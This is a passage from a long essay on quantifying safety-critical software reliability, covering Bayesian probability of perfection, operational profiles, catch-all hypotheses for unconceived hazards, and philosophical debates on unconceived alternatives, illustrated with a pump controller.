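Zhao considers the belief in the last row unreasonable and offers the numbers in the others only as illustrations. Under the middle row's distribution, an imperfect system has only about a 1 in 4,300 chance of failing less often than once in 10 million demands. That may be fair for ordinary programming mistakes, but it is hard to defend for a specification that omits a rare hazard. For such a specification, the last row's lump of probability just above zero is closer to what an assessor ought to believe.

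The uniform distribution makes the same kind of hidden contribution. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes this estimate as common in safety applications. Salako and Muhammad (2025) measured the distribution's effect in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. To claim a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands, an assessor who assumes a uniform distribution needs 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor keeps only a few of the probabilities that the uniform distribution implies, and takes the worst case for the rest, the requirement rises to between 39,000 and 47,000.

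Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, use the method to estimate something more useful, the chance that a system survives its next m demands. The assessor has to state only p. In the worst case, all the imperfect systems have the same failure rate, low enough that they would probably have passed the n demands so far but high enough to create a real risk of failure in the next m. For p = 0.9 and 1,000 demands without failure, the chance of surviving another 1,000 is at least 97.4%. For another 9,000 it is at least 92.9%, and for any number it is at least 90%.

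Failure-free operation has therefore cut the worst-case chance of failure over a further period as long as the record from 10% to under 3%. Over a lifetime, it adds nothing to the worst-case guarantee, which comes entirely from p. A single failure reduces the guarantee to zero, because it rules out perfection and the assessor has said nothing about how bad an imperfect system can be.

### The prior comes from past systems

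The assessor took p = 0.9 from the class of verified software. The class of all safety-critical software would have given 0.8, and the class of verified monitors 0.96. Could the controller's own operating record make the choice of class unimportant?

Failure-free operation over n demands multiplies the odds that the system is perfect by 1/E[(1 − q)ⁿ], where q is the probability of failure per demand if the system is imperfect. This factor doesn't depend on the starting odds. With a uniform q and 1,000 demands, it is 1,001, which raises starting probabilities of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.96 to 0.9998, 0.9999 and 0.99996. The choice of reference class then hardly matters. If flaws show up so rarely that q is tiny, the factor is about 1, the probabilities stay near their starting values, and the choice of class matters as much as before.

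Zhao points out that an assessor who relied on personal confidence instead could not express very small doubts, and that nobody would claim to have a doubt of 10⁻⁵ about something. He suggests estimating the fraction of imperfect programs that a development process produces, and using the average of that estimate as the starting probability for a particular program. Bertolino and Strigini made a similar proposal in 1998. For a claim that depends on formal proof, they wanted to know how often similar methods, applied to similar problems, had failed to reveal defects. They saw no special difficulty in the statistics, but nobody was collecting them. Little has changed since, with seven verified systems on record.

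### Years of testing

Measuring the failure rate directly, without considering whether the system is perfect, is hopeless at the rates airliners need. The 114,000 years of testing that Rushby cites for a single computer come from *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA. Even ten thousand computers running side by side would need 11 years. Writing several versions of a program does not solve the problem, because showing that the versions fail independently would take a comparable amount of testing.

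Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an assessor starts with vague beliefs, a system that has run for t hours without failure has about an even chance of running for another t hours without failure. A test therefore supports predictions only about as far ahead as it has already run, unless the assessor was already confident before it began.

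How far ahead a prediction must reach depends on the application. Bertolino and Strigini calculated the chance that a system gets through its whole life without a failure:

| System | Demands in its lifetime | Failure rate 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor protection system | 60 | 0.94 | 0.99999 | nearly 1 |
| Flight-critical system, all airliners of one type | 3.6 million | nearly 0 | 0.70 | 0.996 |
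| Critical system in a car, 1 million sold | 3 billion | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | 0.05 |

A probability of perfection of 0.9 would guarantee at least 0.9 in every row, which is the main attraction of arguing from perfection.

Like the reactor system, the pump controller rarely faces a demand, because dangerous pressure seldom occurs. If it happens twice a year, the controller needs 500 years in service to face 1,000 demands. Engineers could simulate 1,000 demands in an afternoon, but the simulator would contain only situations that somebody programmed into it. If nobody thought of frost, the simulated sensor never freezes. Simulated tests are therefore good evidence about known hazards but almost none about unconceived ones, for which the only direct evidence comes from real demands.

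### The operational profile

A system's failure rate depends on both its program and its operational profile, the distribution of situations it encounters in use. Ariane 5 was lost on its first flight while using guidance software that had flown successfully on Ariane 4. Ariane 4 accelerated more slowly, so its record did not cover the conditions of the Ariane 5 flight.

All the formulas above assume that future demands come from the same profile as past ones. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, examine what this requires of a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. They count only decisions made under one fixed set of operating conditions, such as dry city streets in daylight at 10 to 15 metres per second with one version of the software. Decisions at slightly higher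 speeds belong to a different set.

The assessor must also know which decisions were right. If the car brakes and no accident follows, the braking may have been unnecessary, so someone has to work out what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad do this with a rule, fixed beforehand, for when the monitor should intervene. That is a reasonable way to label thousands of decisions, but the rule is itself a specification. If it omits a hazard, the log will record a wrong decision as a success unless an accident reveals the mistake. They also found that logs that record failures but not their type can support dangerously optimistic claims, even in calculations meant to be cautious.

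Some researchers try to carry evidence across a change of profile. In a numerical example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a self-driving car has passed 200 scenarios without failure in its new setting. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises the conservative confidence in a low failure rate from 0.844 to a ceiling of about 0.899. The assessor's starting beliefs determine that ceiling, including the belief that the new setting is no worse than the old one. The example supports this belief with the lower share of adverse scenarios in the new setting (9%, compared with 14% in the old), but these figures cover only the adverse scenarios that somebody had thought to count.

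Demands within one profile can also be too similar to count as independent evidence. A thousand stops in the same summer, with the same liquid in the pipe, provide less evidence than a thousand independent ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops the assumption of independence and finds that, as the failure-free record grows, conservative confidence in a failure-rate limit rises at first and then falls towards zero. Strongly correlated outcomes could also produce a long run without failures, and in the worst case this explanation eventually outweighs a low failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that the decline does not happen if the assessor assigns some prior probability to the system being perfect. In its example of a reactor safety system, that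 probability is 70%, so here too the conclusion depends on a figure that did not come from the tests.

### The 2014 proposal

Airlines put new aircraft into service with far less flight testing than these calculations seem to demand. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offered an explanation and proposed to test it. An aircraft type may make 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights in its lifetime, while flight tests before certification might supply only 1,000. But certifiers initially need confidence only in the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying. If those months pass without failure, the longer record can support the next six months with a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues say the failure-free record should exceed a tenth of the total flights predicted, when the probability of perfection is above 0.9.

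This is a plausible account of what certification does. The process limits how many people a bad surprise can harm, but it does not lower the chance of one over the whole life of the type. Before the first flight, an assessor who starts at 0.9 should still expect up to a 10% chance that the software fails at some point. The account also assumes that the larger fleet operates under the same profile, although growth usually brings new routes and climates.

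Rushby and colleagues proposed two checks. To test the numbers, they would ask certifiers to imagine 100 software systems that had met a particular group of objectives in the airborne guidelines, and to estimate how many might ever fail because of flawed low-level requirements. Separately, they would count how many real systems had been in use without such failures. For the second check, they would show certifiers the completed model and ask whether they found it believable enough to build on.

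They acknowledged weaknesses in both sources of numbers. Certifiers' answers would measure what certifiers believe, and a count of failure-free systems would include every flawed system whose flaw has not yet caused a failure.

Nobody appears to have published results from either check. In 2022, Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini formalized the staged argument for self-driving cars, with limits on how far ahead each stage may predict. Their calculation also starts from a probability that the assessor must supply.

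## Can a probability be assigned to a hazard no one has thought of?

Failure-free operation hardly reduces the doubt about rare unconceived hazards, such as frost in the pump's sensor tube before anyone thought of it, so the assessor has to start with some probability for them. The assessor also has to assign that probability to a hypothesis. Philosophers use the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed possibilities is true.

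Bayes' rule makes the catch-all necessary. For listed hypotheses H₁ to Hₙ, a catch-all C and evidence E, the rule is

P(H₁ | E) = P(H₁) P(E | H₁) / [P(H₁) P(E | H₁) + … + P(Hₙ) P(E | Hₙ) + P(C) P(E | C)]

P(H₁) is the prior, and P(E | H₁) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The denominator is the total probability of the evidence, which is correct only if the listed hypotheses cover every possibility exactly once. Adding "something else" completes the list by definition, but the assessor then has to supply a prior and a likelihood for it.

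The prior looks easy to assign, since it is whatever probability the listed hypotheses leave over, but the likelihood is harder. Titelbaum (2024) points out that if general relativity is false, it isn't clear what experimental results to expect. Similarly, if the pump's specification is wrong in a way nobody has thought of, the chance of a clean series of trials depends on what the error is. When the alternatives to a hypothesis form a known, finite list, their likelihoods can be averaged, but such lists are rare in physics, as Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906. He argued that two contradictory theorems in geometry leave no third option, but light might be neither particles nor waves.

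### Clean trials and an anomaly

Suppose the assessor starts with these priors for the pump controller:

- 0.95 that the specification is right
- 0.04 that its pressure limit is too high, the one listed error
- 0.01 that something else is wrong with it

Engineers then run a series of trials, and the controller passes them all. A right specification makes this certain, and a wrong limit would let the controller pass with probability 0.05. If x is the unknown likelihood of clean trials under the catch-all, the catch-all's probability afterwards is

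0.01x / (0.95 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.05 + 0.01x)

This ranges from 0 if x is 0 to about 0.0104 if x is 1. The assessor can't say what x is, but a rare hazard that the trials didn't reproduce would make x close to 1, so the cautious choice is 0.0104. The probability that the specification is right then lies between 0.988 and 0.998.

Suppose instead that the trials produce an anomaly. On a cold morning, the pump speeds up but the pressure reading doesn't move. This has a probability of only 0.001 under both named hypotheses. If it also has a probability of 0.001 under the catch-all, the catch-all's own probability stays at 0.01. If it has a probability of 0.5 under the catch-all, the catch-all's own probability rises to about 0.83, and the probability that the specification is right falls from 0.95 to 0.16. The two calculations differ only in the probability of the anomaly under the catch-all.

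The next table varies the catch-all's prior too, dividing the rest between the named hypotheses in the same proportion of 95 to 4.

| Catch-all's prior | After clean trials (at most) | After the anomaly, likelihood 0.001 | After the anomaly, likelihood 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00104 | 0.001 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.0104 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.104 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.998 |

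After clean trials, the upper limit is almost exactly the prior, so nearly all of the problem comes from the unjustified prior and little from the missing likelihood. After an anomaly, both the prior and the likelihood matter, and the evidence doesn't determine either.

Leaving out the catch-all still gives it a prior of zero, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. An assessor with only the two named hypotheses would give a 96% probability that the specification is right, both before and after the stuck reading. The British statistician Dennis Lindley recommended giving zero probability only to logical falsehoods, a principle he called Cromwell's rule.

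Another approach is to list every hypothesis in advance, so that none is left out. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, defend a scheme of this kind that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It spreads the prior over all computable hypotheses and gives more weight to those that a shorter program can express. Some program on that list predicts a stuck reading on a cold morning, though it contains no concept of frost. The scheme is attractive as an ideal, but nobody can compute its weights exactly, and they depend on the programming language used to measure length, so it gives the pump assessor no usable number.

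### Declining to give a number

The philosopher Abner Shimony, who discussed the catch-all hypothesis ("none of the above") in 1970, thought it should have no numerical prior. Wenmackers and Romeijn agree in *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2015). Scientists set priors largely by comparing hypotheses that come from theories, and no theory produces the catch-all. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) describes Shimony's view that a person's probabilities hold only relative to the hypotheses somebody has seriously proposed, and that this set grows as people propose more. On this view, an assessor has no probability for a hazard that nobody has conceived.

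The American statistician Leonard Savage was more relaxed. In a discussion published in 1962 and excerpted in Barnard (2015), *The "catch-all" factor*, he replied to the British statistician George Barnard that adding "something else" works well enough if one can honestly believe it to be rather improbable. The clean trials support this because they leave a small prior small, but the anomaly doesn't, because it can raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to a third. For a pump specification, the dispute is over whether "something else" is improbable.

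Wesley Salmon, a philosopher of science, thought the catch-all's likelihood hopeless to determine. To know it, he wrote in *The Appraisal of Theories* (Salmon, 1990), one would have to "predict the future course of the history of science". His solution was to compare only stated theories. Dividing Bayes' rule for one hypothesis by Bayes' rule for another cancels the denominator, and the catch-all goes with it:

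P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(H₁) P(E | H₁)] / [P(H₂) P(E | H₂)]

For the pump, the odds of a right specification against a wrong limit start at about 24 to 1, and clean trials raise them to 475 to 1. This calculation uses no assumption about unconceived hazards. But the stuck reading leaves the odds at their initial 24 to 1, because it is equally unlikely under both hypotheses. The specification may nevertheless now have only a 16% chance of being right.

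Salmon gives an example from the 1830s, when the optician David Brewster still held that light consists of particles, partly because he couldn't see how a wave theory would explain why a gas absorbs one colour and lets a nearly identical one through. The wave theory explained diffraction effects that Brewster's theory could not. Salmon remarks that, seen from the late twentieth century, neither theory could overcome its difficulties. Someone who compared only the two would have ranked them without learning that the catch-all hypothesis (neither is right) was true.

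A designer choosing between two drafts of a specification only needs to compare them. A regulator deciding whether the pump may run needs to know the probability that the better draft is wrong, and Salmon's ratio doesn't give that probability either before or after someone thinks of the hazard.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo draws a harsher conclusion in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (2021). She argues that Bayesian methods can reconstruct a scientific problem after the fact but don't solve it. One of her targets is the Bayesian treatment of Duhem's problem, which is that a failed prediction doesn't show which of the assumptions behind it is false. The stuck reading on the pump could come from the sensor, the program, the test rig or the specification. A Bayesian can divide the blame only after choosing priors and likelihoods for every possible cause, including those nobody has identified.

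Mayo objects to the catch-all because she thinks a test of a hypothesis should show that the evidence would be improbable if the hypothesis were false, and a Bayesian can't show this without the catch-all's likelihood. She proposes testing for one specific error at a time and asking whether the test would probably have exposed it. The trials would have exposed a wrong pressure limit with probability 0.95, so passing them is good evidence against that error, and no prior is needed.

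She is right that the clean trials don't test the claim "nothing is wrong with this specification". Her case is weaker where the assessor only wants an upper limit on the probability of the catch-all, because the likelihood can't exceed 1, which is enough to keep that probability from rising much above its prior. Her own method of testing for one error at a time also gives no number for unconceived hazards, because nobody can calculate the chance that a trial would have exposed an error that nobody can describe.

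### Taking new hazards out of the catch-all

The philosopher John Earman discussed the idea that when someone conceives a new hazard, its probability is "shaved off" the catch-all. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the doctors' catch-all is that some unknown disease causes a patient's symptoms. When they discover a new disease that could explain the symptoms, they take it out of the catch-all, and a smaller catch-all remains.

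The pump assessor could treat frost the same way, giving it 0.004 of the 0.01 for "something else" and keeping 0.006 for everything still unknown. The 0.95 and the 0.04 would not change. This approach provides a number, the original 0.01, before anyone thinks of the hazard, but it gives no reason to choose 0.01 over 0.1.

According to Wenmackers and Romeijn, Earman was dissatisfied with this approach because he worried that later theories would get smaller and smaller probabilities. Suppose each newly conceived hazard takes half of what the catch-all has left. After five discoveries, the catch-all's probability has fallen from 0.01 to about 0.0003, and after ten to about 0.00001. The assessor has now missed ten hazards but thinks a further omission is about a thousand times less likely than at the start. A sensible person would probably think it more likely, since repeated oversights are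 some evidence of further ones.

Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the shrinking reserve by never stating how large it is. Their "open-minded Bayesianism" has two forms. The "vocal" form gives the catch-all a prior τ and a likelihood x but leaves both as symbols. These symbols appear in the probability of every hypothesis, so none of those probabilities can be calculated, but the ratios between listed hypotheses can. The "silent" form drops the symbols and makes every probability conditional on the truth being on the list. Wenmackers and Romeijn recommend using the silent form and switching to the vocal form only when someone proposes a new hypothesis.

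Their example is a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for Salmonella. She assumes a dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one. All five tests are positive. The probability of this is 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one, so if she considered the two equally probable beforehand, carelessness is now about three million times more probable. Then it occurs to her that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make five positive results certain. If she gives this hypothesis the same prior as the others, it is 3,125 times more probable than a careless kitchen. Her probability for a careless kitchen falls from nearly 1 to about 0.0003, although she has tested no more dishes.

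The example convincingly describes what people do when they think of a better explanation. For the pump, the assessor would condition on the new list and work out how well frost explains the old anomaly. If frost has a retroactive prior of 0.004 and a probability of 0.5 of producing the stuck reading, its posterior probability is about 67%. With a retroactive prior of 0.0004, the posterior is 17%.

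The assessor chooses that prior in hindsight, but with much better evidence than before. Once the hazard has been identified, engineers can look up how often sensor tubes freeze at similar plants. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest using base rates in this way, and note that the usual reference class problem then arises. It doesn't arise for an unconceived hazard, because nobody can collect cases of it.

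The theory gives no probability for the strips before the inspector thinks of them, or for frost before the assessor does. Wenmackers and Romeijn acknowledge that their rules determine what a person should believe only on the supposition that the truth is on the current list. They note that τ could be extremely close to 1, for a radical sceptic who still compares theories by the evidence, or extremely close to 0, for someone practically certain of the list. A regulator would want to know which of these people had assessed the pump, but both would give the same ratios between the probabilities of the listed theories.

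Sterkenburg and de Heide object that open-minded Bayesianism leaves it unclear what its indefinite prior τ means. If τ has a definite but unknown value, it limits how much probability a new hypothesis can receive. If τ has no value, it may set no limit, but then it hardly seems to be a probability.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's more practical objection concerns learning. An ordinary Bayesian whose countable list of hypotheses includes the true one will almost surely converge on it as data come in. They prove that open-minded versions of Bayesianism lose this guarantee, even after someone has proposed the true hypothesis, because an endless stream of false hypotheses made to fit the existing data can keep displacing it. Engineers have a similar problem after any incident, since someone can always invent a story in which what happened was bound to happen.

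Their remedy limits the priors of new hypotheses and gives a new hypothesis no credit for earlier data. It sets the hypothesis's likelihood for that data to the probability the assessor had already given the data. Under this rule, frost would get 0.001 for the stuck reading, like everything else on the list, and would stay at about 0.4%. If the engineers then chilled the sensor tube on purpose and the reading stuck, frost would rise to 80%, because it makes that result certain while the other hypotheses still give it a probability of 0.001. The drawback is that a true explanation gets no credit for the anomaly that led someone to think of it. This matters little when a test is easy to run, as here, but a lot when the only evidence is an accident that nobody can safely repeat.

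Both proposals deal only with hypotheses someone has already put forward. Their mathematics doesn't cover how people think of new hypotheses or when they should start looking for them. Wenmackers and Romeijn mention one possible trigger for looking, which is evidence that every listed hypothesis makes very improbable. The stuck reading is evidence of that kind. But when a specification omits a rare hazard, trials will usually be clean until the accident, and clean trials don't provide this trigger.

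### Keeping the old ratios

Economists have studied the same change under the name of awareness growth, which means coming to consider a possibility that was not previously on one's list. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for it in 2013 that they called reverse Bayesianism. When a person becomes aware of something new, the relative probabilities of the possibilities already considered should stay the same:

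P_new(E) / P_new(F) = P_old(E) / P_old(F)

Suppose an assessor without a catch-all assigns a probability of 0.96 that the specification is right and 0.04 that it has a wrong limit. The assessor then thinks of frost and gives it 0.1. The old probabilities shrink to 0.864 and 0.036, and their ratio is still 24 to 1. The rule determines how the old probabilities shrink but not how much probability frost gets, and it can't be applied until someone thinks of frost.

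In 2021 the philosopher Anna Mahtani objected to the rule that the probabilities of propositions you already had in mind should keep their ratios when you become aware of a new possibility. In her example, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" have the same probability. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. The rule requires both propositions to keep their ratio to "the landlord is singing". But "a tenant is singing" now also covers the case where the other tenant is singing, so both ratios can hold only if that case has probability zero.

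The same conflict is more damaging for the pump assessor. When a wrong limit was the only error on the list, "the limit is wrong" and "the specification is wrong" each had odds of 24 to 1 against. If the assessor gives frost a probability of 0.1, the odds against a wrong limit are still 24 to 1, but the odds against a wrong specification fall to about 6 to 1. So the rule can't apply to both propositions, and the one the regulator cares about is "the specification is wrong."

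A catch-all removes this conflict. With the original priors, a wrong specification has probability 0.05, split between the wrong limit and "something else". Moving 0.004 from "something else" to frost leaves every old probability unchanged. This is a good reason for a reverse Bayesian to include a catch-all, but the ratios are then correct only because the assessor has already chosen a figure for the unknown.

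Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued, also in 2021, that the rule is compelling under its supporters' assumptions but is not a general requirement of rationality. Thinking of a new possibility can itself bear on the comparison between old ones. If the pump's designers forgot frost, perhaps nobody on the team visited the plant, and a team that never visited may also have got the pipe's limit wrong. The assessor would then have good reason to lower the 24 to 1 odds favoring a right specification over a wrong limit, though neither hypothesis mentions temperature. Steele and Stefánsson also conclude that awareness growth blurs the boundary between old and new beliefs, so no general rule can say what it means to change one's mind as little as possible. Their account restricts a rule for revising beliefs and does not give a hazard a probability before anyone has thought of it. Anyone who expects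 to discover new possibilities may still give a catch-all some credence, but it has to rest on evidence about such discoveries.

*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) generalizes reverse Bayesianism to cases where a person learns a new distinction and a new fact together. Suppose a patient assigns probability 1/2 to disease A and 1/4 each to B and C. The doctor then reports that C has two variants and that tests have ruled one of them out. The patient first has to divide C's probability between the variants, say 1/8 each, and then condition as usual. This raises A to 4/7, B to 2/7, and the remaining variant of C to 1/7. A is still twice as probable as B, because the news counts against neither.

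Piermont's rule doesn't determine how to divide C. If the patient thought the excluded variant accounted for four fifths of C, A would rise to 5/8 instead. When the discovery adds a dimension independent of every distinction the person had drawn before, the rule requires only that whatever had probability zero still has probability zero.

Unconceived hazards can be of either type. The dangerous case on G-VATL combined conditions that the designers already had concepts for, whereas temperature may have been absent from the pump's specification. Suppose the assessor learns that the plant freezes every winter. If freezing sites accounted for a tenth of the probability that the specification is right and nine tenths of the probability that the limit is wrong, the odds of a right specification against a wrong limit fall from 24 to 1 to under 3 to 1. With the shares reversed, they rise to over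 200 to 1. Piermont's rule permits both. He thinks it should, since a discovery unrelated to anything considered before can reasonably change everything. That seems fair, but it means the rule constrains beliefs least for the hazards least related to anything considered before.

### Betting that the list is incomplete

An assessor might reply that this overstates the importance of the catch-all's lack of content, since "some hazard is missing from this list" is an ordinary proposition. An editor can think it 90% likely that a manuscript contains another misprint, and bet on it, without knowing where the misprint is or what it looks like.

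Schipper (2022) develops this idea in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*. A person who can't name a future discovery can still have beliefs about whether the next thing to turn up will be new, or whether it will be the same as the thing found on an earlier occasion. Such beliefs obey the ordinary rules of probability. Schipper shows which patterns of choice among bets correspond to a well-known prediction rule, in which the probability that the next item is new is

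(αk + θ) / (T + θ)

Here T is the number of items seen so far, and k is the number of different kinds among them. The parameter θ reflects how much novelty the person expected at the start, and α, between 0 and 1, reflects how strongly past novelty raises the expectation of more.

Suppose plants have reported 50 pressure incidents, arising from 12 different hazards. With θ = 1 and α = 0, the probability that the next report involves a new hazard is about 2%. With θ = 1 and α = 0.5 it is about 14%, and with θ = 10 and α = 0.5 it is about 27%. Schipper's result allows an observer to recover θ and α from a person's choices, which makes the belief measurable. But people with different parameters would still disagree coherently about the same 50 reports. The rule also assumes that every report comes from the same kind of process, which is questionable when each plant has its own equipment and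 way of reporting.

Karni and Vierø had already extended their approach in 2017 to people who know that their awareness is incomplete and hold beliefs about becoming aware of a new outcome. Unlike reverse Bayesianism alone, both this model and Schipper's allow a probability to be assigned before anyone conceives of the hazard. That probability represents a person's belief, as shown by what they would choose.

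The reply shows that an assessor can give a probability to a hazard's existence without describing the hazard, and that Shimony's refusal to assign one is stricter than probability theory requires. But using the bet still raises several difficulties.

Taken literally, "some hazard is missing from this list" is almost certainly true for any real pump, because no list mentions every way a meteorite or a saboteur could burst the pipe. For 0.01 to be a sensible probability, the assessor has to say which omissions matter, for instance those with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm in a year. Anyone who wants to settle the bet must then estimate that chance for the omitted hazards.

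Someone who bets that a specification omits a hazard wins if one is found, but can never conclusively lose, because no inspection can prove that nothing is missing. A practical contract would pay out if investigators report a missing hazard within a set period, say twenty years. Its price would reflect the chance that a hazard is both missing and reported in time, rather than the chance that one is missing. If the chance of a missing hazard is 5% and investigators have a one-in-five chance of reporting it within the period, the fair price of a ticket that pays £100 is £1. The price is the same if the chance of a missing hazard is 1% and investigators are certain to report it.

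A bet can supply the catch-all's likelihood only through a second, conditional bet. The assessor would offer odds that the next 1,000 trials will be clean, with the stakes returned if no hazard is missing. Nobody can tell whether to return the stakes until a missing hazard turns up, so there is even less to check these odds against than there is for the price of the first bet.

The price does not give the probability of harm either, because that also depends on how often the hazard would defeat the controller. The assessor could bet on that frequency too, but would again be pricing a property of something nobody can describe.

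The greatest difficulty is that different prices can be equally coherent. An assessor who would pay £1 for the ticket and a colleague who would pay £20 can both obey every rule of probability, including Piermont's and Karni and Vierø's. To persuade the colleague, the assessor would need evidence about similar lists, such as how often engineers believed a list of hazards was complete and later found it wasn't.

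## Does the history of overlooked hazards tell us about the next system?

Nobody seems to have recorded how often engineers thought a list of hazards was complete and later found a gap. The philosopher Kyle Stanford did something similar for scientific theories in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often support a theory by elimination, listing the possible explanations, ruling out all but one and accepting the last. This works for a detective who knows that one of five people in a locked house committed the murder. Stanford argued that it fails for theories about subjects such as the structure of matter, because the true explanation may not be on the list.

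His main cases come from early research on heredity. Charles Darwin thought that the features of a parent's body directly caused the same features in the child, and did not consider that some hidden material might cause both. August Weismann did not think of a way for specialized cells to keep a full copy of an organism's hereditary information. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, sets out Stanford's argument in three steps, roughly as follows:

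1. Past scientists typically failed to conceive of alternatives to theories that were successful at the time.
2. So present scientists fail to conceive of alternatives to their own successful theories.
3. So we should not believe today's best theories insofar as they rest on elimination.

Safety arguments rest on elimination too. Engineers list the hazards, show that the system deals with each one and conclude that it is acceptably safe. The argument carries over almost word for word:

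1. Past hazard lists that competent people thought complete typically omitted real hazards.
2. So the pump controller's list probably omits one.
3. So we should not believe that the controller's specification is right insofar as that belief rests on having dealt with every listed hazard.

Step 2 matters a great deal to the pump assessor because ruling out the listed errors does not rule out the catch-all hypothesis, whose prior therefore limits how probable a right specification can become. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* applies the same limit to theories. If there is probably an unconceived theory as plausible as the best one we know, the probability of the known theory can never rise above about one half. Similarly, if the pump's list were more likely than not to omit something that matters, the probability that its specification is right would stay below one half.

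### Are today's engineers better at making lists?

Stanford's argument resembles an older one, the pessimistic induction, which holds that today's successful theories will probably turn out to be false because most past ones did. One can answer the older argument by claiming that today's theories are better tested. But Stanford's generalization is about scientists, and better testing doesn't answer it because testing can only select among theories that somebody has already thought of. To answer Stanford, one would have to claim that today's scientists are better at thinking of alternatives. The philosopher Anjan Chakravartty called Stanford's version a red herring in *What you don't know can't hurt you* (2007), and Magnus disagrees.

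Old hazard lists from unverified software are also relevant to verified systems, because a proof improves the program relative to its specification but does little to help anyone think of hazards such as frost. A failed proof can expose a forgotten case, as the seL4 team found, but only if the formal model can express that case.

A better reason to think lists have improved is that a community can find what an individual misses. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff 2011) discusses a reply by Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith, who point out that Stanford's evidence mostly concerns individuals. Other scientists soon found the possibilities that Darwin and Weismann had missed, and today's scientific community is much larger. Engineers also have a community, with accident databases, standard checklists and regulators. The gap on G-VATL is an example,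 because regulators had recognized the danger long before the incident.

How much the community helps depends on the hazard. Buonocore, Margoni and Pero (2023) argue in *Conceiving the Inconceivable* that the strength of Stanford's argument varies with whether scientists could have conceived the missing theory at the time. For a hazard like the one on G-VATL, which could be identified using only familiar ideas, a better search would help, and an old record may overstate today's omission rate. For a hazard that depends on physics or chemistry that nobody yet understands, a larger community can't help until somebody makes the discovery.

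In *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science* (2015), Stanford answers Forber and Godfrey-Smith by arguing that scientific communities have become worse at considering alternatives. He blames three changes that he thinks make it riskier to challenge the accepted view: science turned from a gentleman's pursuit into a profession, governments began to fund projects through peer review, and research became "Big Science". He cites an experiment in which reviewers rated made-up studies of conventional treatments above equally strong studies of unorthodox ones.

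This answer applies poorly to hazards. A missed hazard can cause an accident, which gives investigators a strong reason to find it, while a missed theory rarely hurts anyone. Engineers may still narrow their search by copying the last project's hazard list and checking it against the same standard everyone else uses, but this is a guess.

Improvement also applies mainly to familiar kinds of system. In *Safety Expertise and the Perils of Novelty*, a paper on new forms of aviation such as urban air taxis, McCormick, Graydon and colleagues (2023) warn that novelty may hide unknown hazards and create new ones. Decades of experience with pumps are of little help in finding hazards that arise because software controls the pump in a new way.

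### Missed tigers

Ruhmkorff objects that a record of misses doesn't show that anything is left to find. People who are bad at spotting tigers may live where there are no tigers, and individual scientists may likewise be bad at finding alternative theories even though few remain. If a field has only a few plausible theories, each discarded theory leaves fewer ways to be wrong, so a history of failure is mildly encouraging.

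He also thinks Stanford's sample is biased. Stanford studied successive theories of the same thing. At most one of them can be true by present standards, so the rest were bound to have missed something. No one can add a clear success to the sample, because no one can show that a current theory has no unconceived rivals.

A collection of accident reports has the same bias, since it includes only hazard lists that failed. But this bias is easier to fix for hazards than for theories. An assessor could take every hazard list that a regulator approved in a given year and follow the systems for twenty years. If omissions were found in 30 of 200 lists, at least 15% of the lists were incomplete. The true share would be higher, since some omissions would still be hidden, but the sample would no longer consist only of failures.

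The tiger objection partly holds too. A pump of a fixed design has a limited number of hazards worth worrying about, and each discovery leaves one fewer to find. But designs change, and a change can create hazards that no one could have found in the original design. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, gives an example from the Space Shuttle. To comply with a workplace-safety directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply insulating foam to the fuel tank. Far more debris then struck the orbiter, and by a later estimate the total probability of losing the crew rose by about 80%.

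One of Magnus's replies doesn't apply to hazards at all. If someone had proposed special relativity in 1785, physicists could reasonably have dismissed it as a sceptic's fantasy, because everything they had observed moved too slowly to show its effects. Magnus concludes that they were justified in believing classical mechanics, even though a better theory was possible. The designers of a pump may likewise have been justified in ignoring frost, and that would matter at an inquiry into who was to blame. But the regulator asked how likely the pipe was to burst, and the designers' justification doesn't stop it from bursting.

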